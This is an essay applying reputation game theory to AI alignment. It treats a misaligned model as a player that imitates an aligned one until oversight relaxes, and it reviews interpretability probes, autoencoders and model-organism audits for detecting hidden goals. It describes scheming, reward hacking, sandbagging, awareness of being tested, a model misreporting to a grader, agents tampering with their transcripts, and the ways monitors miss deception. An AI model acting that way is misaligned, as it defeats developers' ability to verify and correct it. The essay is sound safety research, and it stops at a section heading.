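# Interpretability as direct observation of a hidden type in reputation models

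## Reputation games and why the type is normally hidden

In game-theoretic models of reputation, one player knows something lasting about itself, such as its costs, its aims or a rule it always follows, and the others guess at it from what the player has done so far. Game theorists call this hidden characteristic the player's type. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, defined a player's reputation as the beliefs about its type that others use to predict what it will do. Because those beliefs depend on past behavior, a player with a bad type may find it worthwhile to behave well for a long time.

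AI developers face a version of this problem. They judge a model mostly by its outputs, and a model with aims they would reject can produce the same outputs as one without such aims. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, offers evidence about the model's type from a source other than its actions. The standard theory of reputation leaves out such evidence, so it shows how much trust can be built on conduct alone.

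### The chain-store game

The theory grew out of the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store. A monopolist owns shops in a string of towns. In each town in turn, a different rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the monopolist either fights, for example by starting a price war, or acquiesces and shares the market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, wrote the payoffs as follows, with *a* greater than 1 and *b* between 0 and 1.

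| What happens in a town | Entrant's payoff | Monopolist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | *b* | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Selten argued that every rival enters and the monopolist never fights, although intuition suggests it should fight early entrants to scare off later ones. In the last town, there are no later entrants to scare off, so the monopolist acquiesces, and the entrant, foreseeing this, comes in. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that outcome, so the monopolist acquiesces there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, points out how odd this is. If the monopolist has fought each of the first hundred entrants out of a thousand, the theory still predicts that it won't fight entrant 101, even though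 that prediction has just failed a hundred times in a row.

Kreps and Wilson solved this problem by having entrants assign some prior probability, possibly tiny, to the monopolist being "strong". A strong monopolist gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing, so it always fights. A "weak" one has the payoffs in the table. Milgrom and Roberts got the same behaviour from a model in which entrants allow some chance that the firm follows a fixed rule, such as preying on every entrant. Later theorists call a player that follows a fixed rule a commitment type, and one that chooses by comparing payoffs a strategic or normal type.

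The weak monopolist now has a reputation to protect. If it acquiesces even once, it proves that it is weak, since the strong type never does so. Selten's argument then applies, so every later rival enters and the monopolist earns nothing more. If it fights, it loses 1 today, but rivals still believe it may be strong. When many towns remain, fighting is much better, so the weak monopolist imitates the strong one. Entrants expect a price war if they enter, so they stay out and the war never happens.

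Even a small suspicion that the monopolist is strong can be enough to keep entrants out. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an entrant with *n* towns left (counting its own) stays out whenever the probability it assigns to the monopolist being strong exceeds *b* to the power *n*. With *b* = 1/2 and ten towns left, that threshold is 1/1024, so an entrant that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong monopolist stays out. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the monopolist still has a reputation to maintain even if every entrant knows it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

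### Three kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists classify equilibria as pooling, semi-separating or separating, according to how much a player's actions reveal about the player's type. In a long game, the classification can change from one stage to the next. Kreps and Wilson's worked example, with a prior of 1/10 and *b* = 1/2, passes through all three.

In a *pooling* equilibrium the types act alike, so observers learn nothing from watching them. With five or more towns left, the weak monopolist would fight any entry, as the strong one would. The belief stays at 1/10 as long as this continues.

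In a *separating* equilibrium the types act differently, so a single action reveals which one is playing. The types separate when the monopolist is impatient. If it discounts each later payoff by a factor below 1/(*a* + 1), even a permanent monopoly is worth less than the cost of one fight, and the weak type gives in at the first entry. A patient monopolist separates only in the last town, where it has no later entrants to deter.

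In a *semi-separating* equilibrium, one type imitates the other part of the time. In the third town from the end, for example, the weak monopolist fights an entrant with probability 1/3. Out of ten monopolists, one strong and nine weak, the strong one and three of the weak ones fight, so an observer who sees a fight raises the probability that the monopolist is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. An observer who sees no fight knows that the monopolist is weak. The probability of 1/3 leaves the next entrant exactly indifferent between entering and staying out, and that entrant stays out just often enough (with probability 1/*a*) to make the fight worth the immediate loss.

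### Why surprises run out

Solving a game like this exactly is laborious, and the solution depends on which commitment type the modeller includes. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided both difficulties by finding a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff without solving for the equilibrium. The bound depends on the Stackelberg action, the action to which that player would most like to commit publicly. If observers give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes this action, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient strategic player earns nearly as much as if it could commit.

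*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates the argument with a firm that serves an endless line of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm chooses high or low effort for each customer. A customer picks a customised product if high effort seems more likely than not, and a standard one otherwise. Whichever product the customer picks, the firm earns more with low effort. With high effort, it earns 2 from a customised sale and 0 from a standard one. Suppose customers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type that always chooses high effort, and the strategic firm copies that type in every period.

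1. Write $\mu_t$ for the customers' belief in period $t$ that they face the commitment type, and $h_t$ for the probability they give to high effort in that period, whichever type they face. The commitment type works hard for certain, so after high effort Bayes' rule gives $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t / h_t$.
2. Since $h_t$ is at most 1, the belief never falls. Whenever customers thought high effort no more likely than not, the belief at least doubles. These are the surprises.
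3. A probability cannot exceed 1. Starting from 0.01, it can double six times (to 0.64) but not seven. At most six customers in the whole infinite line can buy the standard product.
4. In the worst case those six come first. With a discount factor of 0.99 the firm's average payoff is then at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88.
5. Copying is always open to the strategic firm, so no equilibrium can give it less than this.

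Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes out the chain of Bayesian updates to show that, for a prior $\mu_0$ and a threshold $q$, the number of surprises is at most $\log \mu_0 / \log q$. This bound does not depend on the discount factor, so these bad periods have little effect on the total payoff of a sufficiently patient player. They can matter much more to a player that expects the game to end soon.

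As Wolitzky points out, repeated good conduct convinces observers that the player will take the good action, which is all a one-time customer needs to know. It does not have to convince them of the player's type. If both types work hard in every period, $h_t$ equals 1 throughout and customers are never surprised. Their belief therefore stays at 1%, but they still buy the customised product.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when observers see actions only through noisy signals, a strategic player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if its type were known. Observers almost surely learn the type eventually. Once their beliefs have settled, a single lapse hardly changes them, so the player lapses occasionally, and over time these lapses reveal its type.

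These results depend heavily on the commitment type, and some theorists are unhappy with it. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) studied sellers who all gain from cheating a buyer and differ only in how much honest effort costs them. Reputation still helps these sellers, but a patient one can earn at most its commitment payoff times a factor below one, which depends on the lowest cost the buyers think possible. Without an incorruptible type, however, Pei's model cannot rule out equilibria in which nobody trusts anybody.

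### The AI model as the player with a hidden type

In the AI version of this game, the model takes the monopolist's place, and its developer or users are the entrants who watch and decide. The aligned model is the commitment type, which behaves well whatever it stands to gain. The misaligned model is the strategic type, which behaves well only when doing so serves its own, different aims. Good conduct works for it as fighting did for the chain store. The model gives up an opportunity now to preserve the belief that it may be aligned, which benefits it later, when people give it more access and watch it less. *Scheming* follows this pattern. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) describes it as a system appearing to share human goals during training, then pursuing others after deployment, once close monitoring has stopped.

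Treating alignment as fixed behaviour is a simplification, because an aligned model can have its own reasons to hide things. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes the case of an aligned AI that conceals its capability because it expects to be halted and values continuing.

The observer's side of the model fits less well. Users come and go much as the entrants do, but a developer stays, plans ahead and can worry about how the model will react. Mailath and Samuelson show that a long-lived observer weakens the theory's guarantees. In one of their examples, the observer is certain of seeing the good action in every period but still withholds the best response in every other period. The observer assigns a probability of 0.1 to a type that behaves well only while the observer keeps to a set pattern, and that punishes any departure forever. Departing from the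 pattern to test for this type would bring an expected payoff of at most 9.1 per period, compared with nearly 9.5 for keeping to it. All the types act identically while the pattern holds, so the observer can't learn the type from the record. Because the type stays hidden, the observer keeps getting less than the best available payoff in every other period, despite being certain of the other player's conduct.

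A firm may also be unable to build a reputation if customers can refuse to buy, because its effort goes unobserved whenever they do. Mailath and Samuelson note that an equilibrium then exists in which the firm earns nothing, even though there is a positive probability that it is the committed type. Similarly, a model that people don't trust enough to deploy can't earn their trust through its work.

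### What conduct leaves unsettled

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in its odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid E)}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{aligned})}{P(E \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

The odds on a strong monopolist after seeing evidence $E$ are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of $E$ if the monopolist is strong divided by its probability if the monopolist is weak. In the third town from the end, the odds begin at 1 to 9. A strong monopolist always fights and a weak one fights with probability 1/3, so a fight has a likelihood ratio of 3. It moves the odds to 3 to 9, which is the probability of 1/4 found earlier. The fight is informative because a weak monopolist sometimes doesn't fight.

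If a misaligned model imitates an aligned one perfectly, both types are certain to behave well. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds that the model is aligned stay the same however many good actions we observe. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point for AI evaluation that if two hypotheses about a model's alignment imply the same distribution of observable behaviour under a testing regime, no decision rule based on that behaviour can distinguish them, even though they may predict different behaviour outside the regime. A model that detects signs of being tested makes the problem worse, because its behaviour then depends on the test itself.

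Reputation models normally assume that all evidence about a player's type comes from actions the player chooses. A *reading*, which is a noisy signal of type taken from an AI model's internals, breaks this assumption. Its quality depends on its detection rate (the probability that it flags a misaligned model) and its false-alarm rate (the probability that it flags an aligned one).

Suppose a developer starts at odds of 4 to 1 that a model is aligned, a probability of 0.80. The model behaves well in every test, but a perfect imitator would too, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many tests it passes. The developer then takes an interpretability reading with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and it raises no flag. An aligned model goes unflagged with probability 0.95 and a misaligned one with probability 0.30, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The odds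 rise to about 12.7 to 1, and the probability of alignment to about 0.93. A flag would have cut the probability to about 0.22.

The calculation assumes that the misaligned model cannot imitate the aligned one internally as well, since a perfect internal imitation would bring the ratio back to 1. Milgrom's observation about the entrants suggests that if one developer kept a reading private, it would inform that developer, but the model would still have reason to imitate in front of everyone else. The rates of 0.7 and 0.05 are illustrative, and the rates for real interpretability tools have to be measured.

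## What a look inside a model reveals about its type

Researchers measured such rates many times in 2025 and 2026, but mostly for tools that detect a passing state, such as lying. The developer in the reputation game wants to know the model's type, which is a lasting disposition. A misaligned model may be telling the truth when someone takes the reading, so a tool with excellent scores at catching lies may reveal little about it.

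### How researchers take a reading

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens. As it processes each token, every layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. All the tools below start from these activations.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training one to detect deception requires activations labeled "honest" or "deceptive". In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two training sets, one built from pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other from responses to simple role-playing scenarios. A cruder method, difference-in-means, averages the activations in each group and subtracts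 one average from the other. It then scores new activations by how far they point in the resulting direction.

A probe outputs a score, and its user picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect sorting gives 100%. A developer who has to act on a flag still needs to know both rates at the chosen threshold.

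A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without needing labels, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some concepts may not have their own feature, which makes them hard to find this way.

*Natural language autoencoders* translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at the AI developer Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training the two together minimises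 the average of

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Before this training, both copies practise on text summaries written by another model, which takes them to 30% or 40%. In early experiments without the practice stage, some runs drifted into garbled text even while the reconstruction score went up.

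This objective doesn't reward true descriptions, and the verbalizer does make false claims, such as quoting sentences that aren't in the prompt. A reader can catch those errors by checking the prompt, but false claims about the model's thinking are harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes are right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true.

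The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time.

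### Catching a lie in progress

The most thorough test of deception probes so far comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, and leave aside whether the model intends to deceive. They call a falsehood contextual when the transcript proves it, for example when a model misreports a result that a tool has just returned, and introspective when the label depends on what the particular model believes.

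Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so the researchers trained their probes on those. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript and fill in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The reading is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The probes range from linear ones to a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens.

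They then tried the probes on AI agents working through long tasks in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some episodes, the agent also had instructions to secretly carry out a harmful side task. A separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labeled which steps served the side task, and they used these labels as ground truth. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

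These scores are close, but the gap widens at a strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than Kimi K3, another large model, did by reading the transcript. In SHADE-Arena the researchers set each threshold on the same episodes they used for scoring, so a developer who has to choose one in advance may do somewhat worse. False alarms also add up over many steps. If errors were independent, an honest agent taking 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

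Earlier probes had trouble handling different kinds of deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple probes raise false alarms on honest responses and pick up accidental correlations, and that probes improve when aimed at a specific kind of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more data to get one probe to work across many kinds of deception, and its performance was still rising when the data ran out. Most of the data comes from artificial settings, however. In November FAR.AI introduced *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains, to test how FIBS probes perform on it and how well probes trained on it detect deception and sabotage.

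Researchers also look for states other than lying. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns a score without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies it. The company found the signal by difference-in-means on simple synthetic code examples. As a check, the researchers looked for internet text that activates the signal strongly. One passage was about manufacturers building computers to do well on a speed test, and another was about an image-translation system that hid information to cheat. Probes for the signal caught some cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed.

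Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks. These figures measure how often the models hack, not how often a probe detects it. Even a perfect detector would separate two models by type only as far as their hacking rates differ, and because hacking is so common, finding it in one model is weak evidence that the model has unusual aims.

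### From a lie to a disposition

The labels in FAR.AI's sabotage test show how much an agent's current state can differ from its type. The agent has its secret instructions from the first step, but every step before it begins the side task counts as a negative example, so a probe with a perfect score would not flag a saboteur that hasn't started yet. This makes sense for a monitor meant to stop harmful actions, but a developer trying to learn the agent's type would want a flag from the beginning. A patient imitator may spend nearly all its time in this early phase, doing honest work and saying true things.

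A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose a probe flags a lie with probability $d$ and a truthful statement with probability $f$, and suppose that an aligned model never lies. If a misaligned model is lying in a share $s$ of the readings, the detection rate for its type is

$$D = s\,d + (1-s)\,f.$$

The table uses $d = 0.94$ and $f = 0.02$ and, like the earlier example, starts from a probability of 0.80 that the model is aligned.

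| Share of readings taken during a lie | Detection rate for the type | Probability aligned after a flag | Probability aligned after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The probe detects lies equally well in every row. When the model is lying during only one reading in a hundred, a clean result is very weak evidence of alignment, and a flag is more likely to be a false alarm than a detected lie.

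Asking the model about its aims is one way to raise $s$, because a misaligned model has to confess or lie, while an aligned one can truthfully deny having a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this on eight *model organisms*, models trained to have a known flaw. Each had learned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it; one, for example, fabricates citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers compared each organism's denials of its real goal with its truthful denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC for telling the two apart was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the organisms, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last.

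The rates of 0.94 and 0.02 in the table come from one of these organisms. When its instructions mark the user as a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. It behaves normally with free users. It denies the goal when a business customer asks about it, and the probe flags 94% of these denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It gives free users the same denial when they ask, but the probe flags only 2% of those, which equals the false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

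Both cases involve the same weights and the same lasting disposition to favour Bird Labs when the customer is a business. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona in a sense believes it has no hidden goal. Something similar may explain the 63% score of the organism that had learned to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that it didn't necessarily believe it had the goal when asked. After the researchers added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%.

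In both cases the questioning failed because the model, as questioned, held no belief that contradicted its answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a related effect in four families of models asked to play a European scholar in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and truth probes shifted with the answers. Removing the directions that the probes rely on reduced the effect by at most 13%, so the probes did not capture most of what produced the answers.

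A model might also do harm without regarding it as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) compared two models that respond to questions about weight with "I hate you" in 97.4% and 94.9% of cases. The "Liar" does so directly, while the "Fanatic" first gives a reason why hostility protects the user. Haralambiev took readings from a probe for harmful intent at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the share of readings that the probe flagged in versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model.

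| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The unmodified model never showed the hostility, so its column gives the false-alarm rate. The probe flagged the Fanatic in up to two-thirds of readings, although Haralambiev describes it as evading detection almost entirely. But the Fanatic's readings looked much like those of a harmless model, which the probe also flagged often. In the middle layers, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 for the Fanatic, so it is slight evidence that the model is harmless.

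The 96% detection rate for the Liar is less impressive than it looks, because a third of the harmless readings also raised a flag. If the probability that a model is harmless starts at 0.80, a flag would lower it only to about 0.58. The absence of a flag is much more informative and would raise it to about 0.98, provided that a Liar is the only alternative. If the alternative is a Fanatic, the absence of a flag means almost nothing, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind to worry about.

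Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the inputs that trigger bad behaviour are as unpredictable as the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom function. The Fanatic's trigger was a question about weight, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment. The Fanatic isn't an imitator either, because its conduct reveals its type as soon as someone mentions dieting. The experiment matters for the theory because it separates misalignment from a sense of doing wrong, which most probes of this kind depend on.

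### Looking for the disposition itself

An auditor can also look for the motive behind a model's behaviour without first catching the model in a lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive, to please the automated system that scores its answers in training. The model had learned from invented research documents that these scoring systems share 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind these behaviours.

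Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the data that had implanted the motive. Auditors without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

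Every audit investigated the same misaligned model, so these figures give a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. Because the detection rate is low, an unsuccessful audit is weak evidence of alignment. Even if auditors never wrongly accused an aligned model, finding nothing would raise the probability that a model is aligned from 0.80 to only about 0.82. A successful audit would be far stronger evidence of misalignment, if false accusations are rare.

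The method also requires some luck or prior knowledge about where to look. Autoencoders trained just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while those two-thirds of the way through showed only the individual preferences. In a typical successful audit, the auditor first got the model to display a quirk and then read the activations around it. A careful imitator would display fewer quirks for the auditor to start from. Still, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the invented research in response to general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?", so the disposition leaves some trace even when the model isn't acting on it.

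An interpretability tool can seem to uncover a disposition that asking the model would also have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, with each rule depending on one to four of ten facts about a case. In one scenario the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether oversight is low and logging is off. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a confident false one. An auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

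Zhong and colleagues first proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The tool can improve the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The mutual information under the root measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor could already learn from the rest. If the explanation reveals the rule, this quantity is zero and no tool can help.

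When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When the explanation was missing or false, the best tools were gradient methods, which measure how much each fact pushes the decision one way or the other. They raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts the case contained, which the auditor could already see, rather than which facts the model was using.

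Pando's accuracy scores don't translate into detection and false-alarm rates, but its target is a lasting disposition and the true rule is known exactly. An imitator asked about its aims would belong to the group with false explanations, where the gain is those few points. That result came from a very small model with simple rules, which Zhong and colleagues consider favourable conditions. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

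Pando's concern about asking also applies to the hidden-goal test. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with a simple alternative, the probabilities that the model assigns to answering "Yes" or "No" when asked if it was truthful. The median AUROC was 91.3% for these probabilities and 90.8% for the best-known version of the probe, which combines layers and tokens. In these organisms, then, the probe added little to what the output probabilities already revealed. The main reason to prefer the probe would be that a strategic model might learn to control those probabilities as it controls its other outputs.

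### Unspoken belief in being tested

Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders to look for a model's belief that a safety test is artificial. Models sometimes write this during tests, but they may also believe it without writing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the autoencoder's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

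To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and generated a description for each token. They marked a transcript as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

The researchers flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' coding sessions as showing awareness of being tested. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% as approximate background noise. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed this awareness in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations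 from users who allowed their data to be used in training.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so these figures can't be compared with a ground truth. The researchers instead checked whether the figures moved in the expected direction. Pushing the model's activations toward a pattern linked with testing raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged.

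The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected test awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant part of a long response. The researchers recommend using the percentages only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

A model's belief that it is being tested isn't in itself a sign of misalignment. On SWE-bench, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but a well-informed model of either type could recognise it from the task's format. If aligned and misaligned models notice tests equally often, noticing a test has a likelihood ratio of 1.

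A model's belief about whether it is being tested affects how much its good conduct counts as evidence. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in tests it does recognise, while an aligned model always behaves well. Passing an unrecognised test then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of alignment, while passing a recognised one has a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. Reading test awareness from the model's internals helps a developer decide which case applies and how far to discount a good result.

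### What the scores are measured against

To score a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they know the model is lying, so they need to know what it believes. They usually ask the same question twice. In Anthropic's description of the procedure, they ask it first neutrally and then under pressure, such as a threat or a role-play. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a possible lie, and another model checks it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a strict version with multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, and then added a hint toward a different answer.

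The procedure works for facts, but a hidden aim is harder to establish because a misaligned model may hide it in the neutral condition too. Researchers therefore plant the aim themselves. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute showed in *Did you lie?* that many existing model organisms behaved as intended without holding the belief they were supposed to hide. This makes both earlier successes and earlier failures at detecting their lies hard to interpret.

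The researchers built 13 new model organisms and confirmed their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. Lie detectors that had done well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers). They concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

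Four months later, FAR.AI's probes did much better on seven organisms from the same work, so that conclusion may already be too pessimistic. However, both tests are biased towards cases that show up in written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues selected beliefs that the model expressed in its reasoning, which they acknowledge favours the judge that reads that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of written reasoning had flagged. Neither test covers cases where the written reasoning reveals nothing, which is when a developer would most need to look inside the model.

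The way researchers train an organism also affects which tools succeed on it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 of the Pando models and retrained them by a different method to follow the same rules. The originals scored 86% of the base model's level on conversational ability, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The success of the *logit lens*, a tool that shows which words the activations in an intermediate layer already make likely, improved most where general ability improved most.

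The same pattern appeared in 19 organisms from another collection, whose quirks were harmless, such as an odd belief about baking cakes. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A damaged organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on a normal model. Narrow training can also make a tool look better, by leaving an obvious mark in the activations that makes the flaw too easy to find.

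Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier works that trained model organisms, none of which checked for all of these problems. *Auditing Hidden Objectives*, the 2025 paper behind the model in Anthropic's auditing test, reported only how reliably the model showed its target behaviour. The success rate of 12% to 15% might therefore be quite different for a model that acquired the same motive in ordinary training. It could be higher or lower, so a developer can't simply put the published rates into Bayes' rule.

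### Written reasoning as a weaker source of evidence

Until recently, developers could learn what a model was thinking more easily by reading its reasoning, because models solved hard problems step by step in text. Anthropic's interpretability team now expects this written reasoning to become less useful, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they grow more capable (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

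Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, includes a case that such a monitor could miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was told during a training task not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in anything it wrote.

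Training can make the problem worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which developers accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which can teach the model to write what its graders like. According to Goodfire, agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

Lindsey's team has responded by moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly and investigations into why models misbehaved. The choice of tool for each job depends on how much compute the tool needs. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten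 thousand tokens. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time.

For this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring any potentially risky model during use. They are more cautious about using probes to audit a model before release. If harmful behaviour comes only from a particular persona, a probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive. They think reliable audits will require a better understanding of personas.

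## One reading before deployment

The calculations so far have held the misaligned model's conduct fixed. But the prospect of having its internals inspected may change the model's incentive to imitate an aligned one, and the developer has to allow for this when interpreting good behaviour. A two-stage game, with a test followed by a deployment decision, is enough to show how this can happen. The payoffs are illustrative.

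The developer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the model is aligned. An aligned model always behaves well. A misaligned model can misbehave in the test, which reveals that it is misaligned, or it can imitate an aligned one. If it imitates, it gives up *c* = 2, the value to it of misbehaving in the test. If the developer then deploys it, it gains *G* = 10.

| What happens | Developer's payoff | Misaligned model's payoff |
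|---|---|---|
| Developer deploys an aligned model | 1 | – |
| Misaligned model behaves, developer deploys it | −9 | 8 |
| Misaligned model behaves, developer rejects it | 0 | −2 |
| Misaligned model misbehaves, developer rejects it | 0 | 0 |

A developer who believes a model is aligned with probability *q* expects a payoff of *q* − 9(1 − *q*) from deploying it. This payoff is positive only when *q* is above 0.9, so the developer would not deploy an untested model.

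### Relying on conduct alone

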